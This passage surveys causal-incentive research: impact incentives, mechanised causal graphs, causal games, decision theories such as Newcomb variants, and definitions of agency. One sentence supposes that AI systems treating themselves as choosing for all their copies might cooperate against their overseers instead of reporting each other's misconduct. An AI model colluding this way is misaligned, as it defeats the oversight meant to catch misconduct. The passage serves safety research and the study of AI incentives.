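An agent can cause harm by changing a variable that it does not use as a means to its goal. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a longer version of the work on incentives that forms a chapter of Carey's 2024 thesis, adds the concept of an impact incentive for such cases. X has an impact incentive if, under every optimal policy, the expected distance between X's value and the value it would have had under a baseline policy exceeds some threshold. The modeller chooses the baseline policy, the threshold and the measure of distance.

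For the mouse's tracks, we can define the distance as 1 if the optimal and baseline policies put the tracks on opposite sides, and 0 otherwise. The optimal mouse goes right. If the baseline is "always go left", the expected distance is 1, because whether or not the mouse slips, it ends up on the opposite side from where going left would have taken it. If the baseline is "always go right", the distance is 0 and there is no impact incentive.

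| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive, relative to going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Cheese's location | 0.05 | No | No |
| Whether the mouse slips | 0.20 | No | No |
| Tracks | 0 | No | Yes |

A diagram with one decision permits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both descendants of the decision, possibly on separate branches. If X is not a descendant, no policy can change it. If no utility node is a descendant, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so the agent has no reason to depart from it. If both are descendants, there is an impact incentive in a model where X and the utility both equal the decision. The agent must choose 1 to maximize utility, which makes X equal 1, whereas X would be 0 under a baseline of always choosing 0.

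Some researchers have proposed limiting side effects with an impact measure, a penalty that grows as a variable moves away from its baseline value. Suppose the mouse loses 0.10 whenever its tracks are not where going left would have put them. Going right now yields 0.60 and going left still yields 0.30, so the mouse still goes right. Only a penalty above 0.40 would make it go left. But even the small penalty gives the mouse an instrumental control incentive on its tracks, because they now affect its utility. If it could go right and still have its tracks where going left would have put them, it would get 0.70 instead of 0.60. Carey points out that an agent with an impact measure will try to control the variable to keep it near its baseline. This is useful if the variable also needs protecting from other influences, but may be unwelcome if the designer only wants the agent to leave the variable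 alone.

### When the agent decides more than once

When an agent makes several decisions, whether an incentive exists at one of them may depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with two dials that opens only at 9-9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, the position of the second dial has an instrumental control incentive, because it determines whether the lock opens. If the agent has set the first dial to 8, there is no such incentive, because the lock stays closed wherever the second dial is set.

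An incentive at a given decision can therefore be present under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. Each of these conditions implies the next. For the second dial, the incentive is present under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

A modeller can rule out all four conditions by treating the other decisions as chance nodes and applying the test for a single decision. If the test rules out an incentive, the agent cannot have it, whatever it does in its other decisions. This works for response, instrumental control and impact incentives, but when the graph permits an incentive, the test does not show which of the four conditions holds.

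### What the criteria leave open

As with the value of information, the arrows alone cannot show that an incentive is present or how strong it is. For example, changing how slippery the ice is changes the mouse's incentive but leaves the graph the same. On the usual ice, giving the mouse the position it would have reached by going left lowers its expected utility by 0.40. If the mouse lands where it chose 51 percent of the time, the difference is 0.016, and at 50 percent there is no incentive.

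Measuring the strength of an incentive can be hard even with plenty of data. Measuring an impact incentive, for example, requires comparing what happens in a case with what would have happened in the same case under another policy, and nobody can observe both. Carey suggests avoiding this problem for impact by comparing how often each outcome occurs under the two policies, which experiments can measure. However, this comparison can miss real effects. When the ice makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, the tracks end up on the right-hand side half the time whichever way the mouse chooses, yet in every case choosing left and choosing right would put them on opposite sides.

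Conclusions about incentives also depend on having the right arrows. On a dry floor, the mouse's position always matches its choice. A diagram with arrows from the choice to both the position and the cheese, but none from position to cheese, would therefore fit everything an observer could see under any policy, and would satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition for a causal influence diagram. But it would wrongly imply that the mouse does not use its position as a means of getting the cheese. Moving the mouse to the other side by hand would reveal which diagram is correct. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show why every arrow between non-decision variables must be causal.

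*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for adding utility nodes to a causal graph. The algorithm creates a utility node for each variable that contributes some value of its own, rather than mattering only as a means, and draws arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects. But it takes the causal graph as given, so it cannot correct a missing arrow between position and cheese.

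Sometimes one graph is not enough. If a single diagram covers both results of Armstrong's coin toss, it has an arrow from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward. The criterion then permits an instrumental control incentive on the world, although the two arrows never operate together. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by drawing a separate diagram for each result.

Even when the causal relationships are clear, the analysis depends on which part of a system the modeller treats as the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning. In this method, a program learns to estimate the reward each action will bring, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its utility, the future state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on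 that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, and changes to the future state become a side effect. The program behaves the same way under both descriptions, so any harm it does to the world may be just as finely tuned to its reward under the second as under the first.

Carey and colleagues also warn about variables that act as proxies for one another. The mouse has no instrumental control incentive on its tracks, but the tracks follow its position, so they end up exactly where they would if the mouse had wanted tracks on the right. Showing that an agent has no incentive to control one variable therefore gives little reassurance if the agent has an incentive to control another that moves with it.

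The criteria also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. Real systems do not, but Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that agents approach optimality as they become more intelligent. They acknowledge that incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on what is true. A mouse that wrongly believes it can summon the cheese by squeaking may squeak, even though an accurate diagram shows no path from squeaking to the cheese.

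The diagrams also assume that the agent chooses actions for their effects. If smoking and cancer only share a genetic cause, then according to the diagram, an agent has no health reason to avoid smoking. But an agent that treats its own choices as evidence might abstain because abstaining would be evidence that it lacks the harmful genes.

The criteria for a single agent can miss influence that an agent has through other agents. For example, a keeper might learn the mouse's habits and put the cheese on the side the mouse visits less often. The cheese is in place before the mouse moves, so the graph has no arrow from the mouse's direction to the cheese, and the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the cheese's location. But if the mouse changed its policy and the keeper noticed, the keeper would move the cheese. Carey notes that when another player observes and responds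 to an agent's policy, the policies can influence each other through paths that the original graph does not show.

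## How a policy depends on the rest of the system

Suppose someone permanently changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. A mouse that learns of the change should now go left, but the diagram D → X → U doesn't show this. An information link into D wouldn't show it either, because it would represent only what the mouse sees on a particular run, not how often the cheese is on each side. Adding the policy doesn't help, because the completed graph is the same as that of the clockwork toy that always rolls right.

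### Mechanism variables

The solution is to represent the rules as variables too. The ordinary variables are now called object-level variables. Each gets one extra parent, its mechanism variable, whose value determines how the object-level variable depends on its other parents. In the mouse example, the mechanism variable X̃ is the probability p that the mouse lands where it chose to go, and Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, so D̃ is the probability that the mouse chooses right.

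Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. The graph also has arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, because the best rule depends on both p and q. The result is a mechanised causal graph. Dawid's diagrams of 2002 already had nodes for mechanisms, and Hammond and colleagues added the arrows between them.

Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best direction changes whenever one of the two factors changes sign:

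| Change | p | q | Advantage of right | Success if the mouse adapts | Success if it keeps going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cheese moved | 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ice treated | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cheese less predictable | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An arrow between mechanisms means that some change to one mechanism, with the others held fixed, would change which rules are best. Not every change has to, as the bottom row shows. The clockwork toy's D̃ has no incoming arrows, and Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this difference.

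### Before or after the agent chooses its policy

The last two columns of the table correspond to two kinds of intervention. The agent knows about a pre-policy intervention when it chooses its policy, but not about a post-policy intervention. In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and its effects can travel along the arrows into decision rules. A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable and leaves every mechanism unchanged. To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the model before solving for the policy, whereas a post-policy change is made after solving.

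Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agent knows, not in when they happen, despite their names. If someone moves the cheese on Monday and the mouse sets off on Tuesday with no way to find out, the intervention is post-policy.

For an animal or a program that learns by trial and error, "knowing" can mean having had enough practice. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly. A mechanism intervention changes every run, so the mouse has time to adjust, while an object-level intervention changes a single run after the mouse has settled into a habit. In the same set-up, an experimenter can measure the decision rule by counting how often the mouse goes each way once it has stopped learning.

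### Which mechanisms matter to a decision

Koller and Milch devised a graphical test, called s-reachability, for whether an agent needs to know one decision rule in order to choose another. Hammond and colleagues extended it to all mechanisms. To test whether the mechanism of a variable V matters to a decision D:

1. Find the agent's utility nodes that are downstream of D.
2. Give V its mechanism Ṽ as an extra parent, leaving out all arrows between mechanisms.
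3. Check whether any path from Ṽ to one of those utility nodes is open, given D and everything the agent observes at D.

If every path is closed, Ṽ cannot change the probabilities of those utilities given the action and the observations. The agent needs only these probabilities to compare its actions.

In one example, a mouse smells cheese and leaves tracks T. C is the side the cheese is on, and the smell M sometimes comes from the wrong side. The arrows are C → M → D → X → U, C → U and X → T. The mouse observes M, so the test conditions on M and D.

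| Mechanism | Path to utility | Open? |
|---|---|---|
| How slippery the ice is | X̃ → X → U | Yes |
| How often the cheese is on the right | C̃ → C → U | Yes |
| How accurate the smell is | M̃ → M ← C → U | Yes, because the mouse observes the collider M |
| How the ice takes tracks | T̃ → T ← X → U | No, because the mouse does not observe the collider T |

If the mouse can also see the cheese, the test conditions on C, which closes the paths from C̃ and M̃. The mouse then doesn't need to know where the cheese usually is or how reliable its nose is, but it still needs to know how slippery the ice is.

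Like the criterion for value of information, the test is sound and complete.

Koller and Milch's tree example shows how the test works with several decisions. Bob can see whether his tree is sick, which blocks the path from Alice's rule for poisoning it to its survival. He can therefore decide when to call the tree doctor without knowing how likely she is to poison the tree. Alice sees whether the doctor came before she decides whether to build her patio, but she still needs to know Bob's rule. A visit is evidence that the tree is sick if Bob calls the doctor only for sick trees, but not if he calls the doctor every year. In the graph, the doctor's visit is a collider between Bob's rule and the tree's sickness, and Alice's observing it opens the path. To decide whether to poison the tree, she needs to know both Bob's rule and her own rule for the patio. One can therefore solve the game one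 decision at a time, starting with the doctor, then the patio, then the poison.

A policy can be optimal overall and still prescribe a bad action in a situation that never occurs. If the mouse sees the cheese and the cheese is always on the right, "always go right" is as good as "go towards the cheese". If the cheese is on the left one time in ten, "always go right" is worse. So q affects which policies are optimal, although it doesn't affect the best action once the mouse has seen the cheese. When an agent only has to do as well as possible on average, Hammond and colleagues therefore also count a mechanism as relevant if it is d-connected to what the agent observes. The original s-reachability test suits an agent that must choose well in every situation, however unlikely.

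### Games and their equilibria

In some games, the decision rules cannot be solved one at a time in any order. In Koller and Milch's example of landowners building along a road, two landowners on opposite sides build without seeing each other's choice, and each one's best plan depends on the other's. The mechanised graph therefore has arrows in both directions between their decision rules. Such cycles are allowed between mechanisms, though not between object-level variables. Koller and Milch treated each such pair as a separate small game, and their program solved the game with 34 plots in about 81 minutes, although the full game tree would have had 3⁶⁸ endpoints.

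A cycle between decision rules works like a pair of simultaneous equations, which may have one solution, several or none, rather than like a loop in time. Hammond and colleagues give each decision a "rationality relation", which lists the acceptable rules for every combination of the mechanisms the decision rule depends on. They use a relation rather than a function because several rules may be equally good. Usually only best responses are acceptable, meaning rules that maximize the agent's expected utility given everyone else's rules, but other relations can describe agents that settle for "good enough" or choose at random. A solution assigns a rule to every decision so that all the relations hold at once. If each agent has one decision and plays a best response, the solutions are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

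This provides the missing path for the keeper who watches the mouse's habits, which runs from the mouse's rule to the keeper's rule and then to the cheese. Suppose the keeper chooses the cheese's side and wants the mouse to miss it. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds, and the mouse succeeds half the time. Now suppose someone makes the mouse go right every time. If the keeper learns of this, the keeper puts the cheese on the left and the mouse's success falls to 0.25, but otherwise it stays at 0.50.

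Several equilibria can exist at once, as in the main example of Hammond and colleagues, which they adapt from the economist Michael Spence. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. There are three kinds of equilibrium:

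| Worker | Hiring system | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes to university | Hires non-graduates; may treat graduates in any way | 5 |
| Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires graduates, and non-graduates with probability 0.8 | 4 |
| Always goes | Hires graduates, and non-graduates with probability at most 0.6 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, a third of non-graduates are hard-working. The firm gets (1/3) × 3 − (2/3) × 2 = −1/3 on average from hiring a non-graduate and the same from rejecting one, so it is willing to randomize. A hard worker is also willing to randomize, because they get 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without one.

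When a game has several equilibria, a causal question has a set of answers. Someone who learns that the worker went to university can rule out the top row, and the worker's expected utility is then 4 or 3.5. If someone instead forces the worker to attend, and the firm doesn't know about the forcing, this rules out no equilibrium. The worker's expected utility can then be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, because in the top row the firm may refuse to hire graduates.

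Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery, a degree is no longer evidence of temperament, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its old rule, and the worker's expected payoff is between 1.75 and 4.25, depending on which equilibrium the two were in before the lottery. Giving a single number instead of this range would be falsely precise without a reason to choose one equilibrium.

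Answering a counterfactual question also requires deciding how much can be inferred from the actual equilibrium about the imagined one. For example, if the worker never goes to university, we might ask what would have happened if the worker always went. Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute every decision rule after the change. They also give an algorithm that keeps the rules the change could not have affected, which uses more of the evidence but is harder to carry out.

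### Interventions that only some agents know about

Hammond and colleagues assumed that either every agent knows about an intervention or none does. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, removed this restriction. They proved that four basic operations are enough to build any causal intervention on a game: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one. "Fixing" can mean giving the variable a new rule or a constant value.

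To work out the result when agents know different things, the algorithm orders the operations so that each agent sees the game as it stands after a certain step. At each step it solves the game, fixes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes, and applies the next operations. If an agent must believe in a change that isn't real, a later step can undo that change.

They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Suppose Alice learns of a new rule under which both go free if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium of the game as Alice understands it, as is mutual defection. Bob doesn't know about the rule and defects. If Alice then cooperates half the time,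 their combined sentence averages 4.5 years, compared with 4 before, so the reward for cooperating has made them worse off together.

An intervention on an ordinary variable can also remove arrows between mechanisms. If every worker has to go to university, a worker's temperament and policy no longer affect whether they have a degree, so the firm has no reason to take the worker's policy into account. Designers can use such interventions to stop one agent's policy from depending on another's without dictating either policy.

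Fixing a decision rule in advance can represent a commitment. In one of Mishra and colleagues' examples, a player gets 2 in the only equilibrium but 3 if it publicly commits to a particular action. That action would be worse for the player against any fixed choice by its opponent, but committing to it helps because the opponent responds to the commitment. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses pre-policy interventions to steer a group of learning agents towards a desired outcome.

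### Models built around equilibrium

Two papers from 2026 treat the cycles differently. One of them, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, replaces the rationality relations with functions, so the values of the other mechanisms uniquely determine each decision rule. The cycle can still have several solutions, each with its own causal model. The paper also restricts decision rules to functions with adjustable parameters, which suits agents that are neural networks.

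*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) models feedback among the players' actions themselves and adds a rule for selecting an equilibrium. An intervention can fix an action or change a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule, and the model then gives the new equilibrium.

Feedback can make a policy's total effect larger than its direct effect. Suppose two firms each produce 12 units minus half of the other's output, so both produce 8. If a subsidy raises the 12 in the first firm's rule to 15, its output rises to 12 and its rival's falls to 6. The direct effect on the first firm's output is 3 units, but the total effect is 4, because the rival cuts back and the first firm expands further in response. A model that breaks the loop by deleting one of its arrows would miss the extra unit.

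Ordinary d-separation can also give wrong results in such loops. Dadgostari and Nazemi use a stricter test, which under their conditions never classifies dependent variables as independent but misses some independencies. They also show that observing a linear system of two or more variables at equilibrium leaves the interactions completely undetermined if the sensors' properties are unknown and it is not known which variables affect which. Recovering the interactions takes experiments that change individual mechanisms, in most cases one for every variable.

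### Mechanisms that depend on one another

Much work in causal machine learning assumes that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. The assumption is useful because it lets a model carry over to new conditions. If someone turns down the sensitivity of a burglar alarm, for example, the assumption implies that only the alarm's mechanism needs updating. Earthquakes will be as frequent as before, but burglars who hear about the change may come more often.

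Decision rules break the principle because agents choose them based on other mechanisms. If we treated the mouse's habit of going right as another independent mechanism, we would wrongly expect the habit to persist after the cheese moved, however long the mouse had to adapt. If q varied across many floors, the mouse's rule would also be correlated with it, so the mouse's habits would be evidence of where the cheese usually is.

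Hammond and colleagues give up only part of the principle, because arrows between mechanisms in their graphs lead only into decision rules. For example, the slipperiness of the ice still does not depend on where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues also keep a weaker form of the principle.

The conflict also depends on how much detail the model includes. In a model of every run, ordinary arrows lead from the outcomes of earlier runs to later choices, and the way the mouse learns can stay the same when the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues show how to merge the variables of such a repeated game to obtain a mechanised graph. In that graph, an arrow such as Ũ → D̃ summarises a history of learning, and it holds only for changes that the agent has had time to adapt to.

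### What an agent treats itself as choosing

Mechanised graphs can also represent a disagreement about what rational choice is. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) begins with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The prediction P is correlated with the decision D, but neither causes the other. In the mechanised graph, both depend on the agent's decision rule D̃, through D̃ → D and D̃ → P̃ → P.

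Causal decision theory evaluates each action by intervening on D. This cuts the arrow from D̃, so the action does not change the prediction, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory conditions on D instead. Taking one box is evidence that the agent follows a rule the predictor will have foreseen, so the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Functional decision theory intervenes on D̃, which changes both the action and the prediction, so it also recommends taking one box.

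Two variants distinguish the theories further. In the transparent version, the agent sees whether the million is there, and the predictor has put it there only if it predicted that the agent would take one box on seeing the money. In the twin version, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program with the same source code.

| Theory | How it evaluates a choice | Newcomb | Transparent | Twin |
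|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on D and on what the agent sees | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Sets D, given what the agent sees | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless causal | Sets D̃, ignoring what the agent sees | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Sets D̃ for every copy, ignoring what the agent sees | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem also shows why a prediction P should depend on the agent's decision rule D̃ and not on its decision D. If the predictor responded to the decision, an agent could take one box exactly when the million was missing, and every prediction would be wrong. The graph would contain the cycle D → P → D, which disappears when P depends on D̃ instead.

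The twin version depends on what counts as changing a decision rule. A physical change to one machine does not affect the twin, but a change to what their shared source code produces affects both. Functional decision theory requires the second kind of change, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a theory of how to find the effects of such "logical" interventions by experiment. They suggest that an updateless version of evidential decision theory, which conditions on D̃, could usually replace functional decision theory.

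The choice of decision theory matters for proposals to have AI systems police one another. These proposals depend on an equilibrium in which each system reports the others' misconduct, but systems that treat themselves as choosing for all their copies might instead cooperate against their overseers.

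## Defining an agent by how it would adapt

If the cheese moves permanently to the left, the mouse learns to go left, while the clockwork toy keeps rolling right. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition concerns what a system would do, so a mouse is an agent even on a floor that never changes.

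### From reasons to a test

The argument starts from Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. An agent takes an action because it "expects" the action to bring about an outcome it wants. Kenton and colleagues put "expects" in quotation marks, and their definition doesn't require the system to have a mind. Many other things produce useful outcomes by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't that size because it would block the pipe.

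If an agent acts because of an action's consequences, then different consequences would have given it a reason to do something else. An experimenter can therefore look for the agent's reasons by changing the consequences and seeing whether its behaviour changes. But an agent acts on the consequences it expects, which may differ from the real ones, so the definition covers only pre-policy interventions, the changes that the agent knows about when it chooses its policy. A person can be told about a change, whereas a mouse needs many runs to learn of it.

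A system that fails to adapt may therefore be an agent that had no information about the change. It is also possible to mistake a simple physical response for adaptation. A wooden plug in a pipe may swell when more water reaches it, but it would swell just as much in a bucket, where there is nothing to block. The mouse, by contrast, would have no reason to adjust to the cheese's location if its choice stopped affecting where it ended up. Kenton and colleagues' formal version therefore requires the response to disappear once the action no longer has any effects.

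### Firms, thermostats and trained programs

A firm that sets prices to maximize profit passes the test. Suppose each item costs 20 to make and the firm sells 100 − P items at a price of P. Its profit, (P − 20)(100 − P), is largest at a price of 60, where it sells 40 items and earns 1,600. Now suppose customers become more sensitive to price, so the firm sells 160 − 2P items instead. At a price of 60, it still sells 40 items and earns 1,600. But if the firm finds out that its sales would now be different at other prices, it will adapt by cutting its price to 50, where it sells 60 items and earns 1,800.

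A thermostat is harder to classify. It responds to the temperature by applying one fixed rule. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, making it colder. The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

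They reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Suppose a program learns to steer a toy mouse on the original ice, and its developers then freeze its policy. If the cheese moves to the left, the program keeps steering right until the developers retrain it on the new floor. They therefore count the training process as an agent but not the frozen policy, which can't adapt without retraining.

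| System | Change | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt if we include how it was made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | No |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Frozen program | The cheese is usually on the left | No | Yes, through retraining |
| Firm | Customers are more sensitive to price | Yes | Yes |
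| Mouse | The cheese is usually on the left | Yes | Yes |

The rock does not count as an agent because the process that formed it did not depend on the pipe. If a plumber had chosen the rock for its size, the plumber and the rock together would count as an agent.

### Other definitions of an agent

On Dennett's view, a system is an agent if treating it as one helps to explain and predict what it does. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) adopts this view for AI systems because it avoids hard questions about minds. But how much treating a system as an agent helps depends on who is predicting and what else they know. Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as an alternative to Dennett's, or an elaboration of it. Their definition depends on what the system would do instead of on how useful it is to treat the system as an agent.

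In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback associated with Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby, an agent is a system whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. A thermostat qualifies if "behaviour" means single actions, but not if it means the rule that produces them. The second reading is close to Kenton and colleagues' definition. Economists and game theorists say that an agent selects a policy to optimize an objective, which also fits that definition, but they need to know in advance who the agent is and what its objective is.

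Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, assess agency by a profile of seven capacities rather than a single test. The capacities are representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards the light and finds a place to settle on a reef ranks low on this profile, but they see little reason to deny that it is an agent. They observe that the more "wired-in" an agent's responses are, the less flexibly it adapts. Their account thus treats goal-seeking behaviour that can't change as a limited form of agency, whereas Kenton and colleagues would attribute the agency to evolution.

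*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) calls a whole physical system an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it ends up at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts. So is a tree, which keeps growing upwards after losing a piece of bark. Flint doesn't consider the tree an agent, because no part of it optimizes another part.

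Flint's definition works without first dividing the world into agent and environment, and it allows for degrees. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball gets stuck behind it, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift the ball over. The barrier changes what rolling achieves, and the robot adapts to that change, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. The two definitions therefore become more similar as the disturbances include more changes to the effects of actions. Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition doesn't show which part of the system is the agent. Flint suggests looking for a part where a tiny change gives the system a new target, as when someone edits the destination in a robot's memory. But changing almost any variable in a causal graph changes the outcome somehow, so it isn't clear how to identify the decisions this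 way.

In *Saving Time* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2021), Scott Garrabrant defines agency as a form of time travel, in which the future affects the past. An agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequences cause the action that precedes them. Garrabrant avoids the paradox by separating the consequences themselves from an abstract model of them, which exists before the choice.

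The mouse's mechanised graph makes the same separation, since its arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃ run against the order of events. The mouse's rule depends on where the cheese usually is, not on where it will turn out to be on this run, so nothing travels back in time. Kenton and colleagues say their definition closely matches Garrabrant's. One difference is that Garrabrant's agent contains a model of the future, whereas a mouse could pass the adaptation test by repeating whatever worked before.

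### Agents, devices and compression

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's view into a calculation. They call a system a device if the observer describes it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal that its outputs serve. Any system can be described in both ways. The calculation starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well each predicts the behaviour:

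P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each hypothesis is an average over many possible devices or many possible goals, and simple descriptions can get more weight. The agent hypothesis also allows for mistakes by supposing that the agent picks a best action only some of the time.

They tried this on a simulated object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it, while an agent could aim for any of the balloons. When the object ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device hypothesis was strongly favoured. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still judged more likely to be an agent,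 because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that the method can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because the direct description is already as short as it can be. The mouse example shows they are right. Suppose the mouse always goes right, and the only two goals we consider are finding the cheese and avoiding it. Orseau and colleagues' formulas then give *n* moves to the right in a row a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), whether or not the mouse is an agent. The probability that it is an agent therefore stays at one half, however long we watch.

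More varied behaviour helps to distinguish an agent from a device. If the mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it ten times on the left and ten times on the right, the record has a probability of 1/121 under the device hypothesis, because the reaction to each side must be learned separately. Under the agent hypothesis the probability is 1/21, so the probability of an agent rises to about 0.85. The objection therefore applies to very simple settings and not to the method as a whole.

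The other objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake something accidentally optimal for an agent. Kenton and colleagues use the example of the rock in the pipe, which doesn't seem well chosen. "It stays where it is" is already a very short description of a rock, and adding that it wants to stop the water wouldn't shorten that description. But the general point holds, because a toy with a light sensor and a fixed rule for rolling towards cheese would get the same 0.85 as the mouse.

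Orseau and colleagues give the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as an example of a system that strongly invites talk of goals, even when it only reacts to the board and doesn't search ahead. Describing its moves directly takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. Yet if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing for more territory unless it was retrained. So it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition unless we include its training.

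However, the network is optimal because something selected its behaviour for a goal. Behaviour that is complicated to describe directly but simple to describe by a goal rarely comes about by chance, so it is good evidence of such selection. Compression can detect this from recordings, without experiments, but it can't detect whether the selection is still going on.

### Reflexes, ants and inherited agency

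A system counts as an agent much more easily if its origins are included. In a comment on a summary of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and, if so, how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle must be. Carey suspects that these questions have no objectively right answers, and thinks the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to do it. Part of the difficulty is deciding which variables in a physical system are policies.

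Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replies that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and that the reflex reflects an "agentic decision by evolution", just as a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. He gives the same answer for the ant.

The reply is consistent, but it also applies to cactus spines and the shape of a seagull's wing. These would be different if the species had evolved elsewhere, so they inherit agency as much as the reflex does. In a longer comment on the same post, Roman Leventov objects that most people think of an agent as a physical thing and will find it strange to call "a system with its creation process" an agent. It might be clearer to say that evolution is the agent and the reflex is its action.

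Still, the idea of inheritance is useful for prediction. A system with inherited agency will tend to behave as if it had a goal in conditions like those that shaped it, and to fail in conditions where its actions have different effects. The frozen program that steers the toy mouse succeeds 70 percent of the time on the floor it learned on, and 30 percent of the time once the cheese has moved. Someone who knows only that it was trained to find cheese would correctly predict the first number but not the second.

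A system also doesn't necessarily inherit its maker's goal along with its agency. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* notes that a program trained on a reward function may not adopt that function as its own goal. This matters a great deal for a system that can keep adapting after its makers have finished with it, but little for a thermostat, which only follows its rule.

### Agents in their own right

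Everitt calls systems of this kind "proper agents", meaning that they are agentic in themselves rather than just inheriting agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not quite qualify. In 2022, Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed.

MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues later used Dennett's classification of agents by how they adapt. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. When the climate gets colder, a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. A mouse on the ice that goes left after failing enough times on the right is Skinnerian. If it saw someone move the cheese and worked out what to do before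 its next run, it would be Popperian.

The scheme suggests that being a proper agent is a matter of degree and depends on the change as well as the system. The mouse can learn where the cheese is, but its taste for cheese comes from evolution. If cheese stopped being nourishing but tasted the same, the mouse might go on looking for it for the rest of its life. The mouse would be a proper agent with respect to the cheese's location but an inherited one with respect to the cheese's food value. A complete definition would therefore have to state which changes the system must adapt to, how quickly, and which parts of the system must stay fixed meanwhile.

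### Language models

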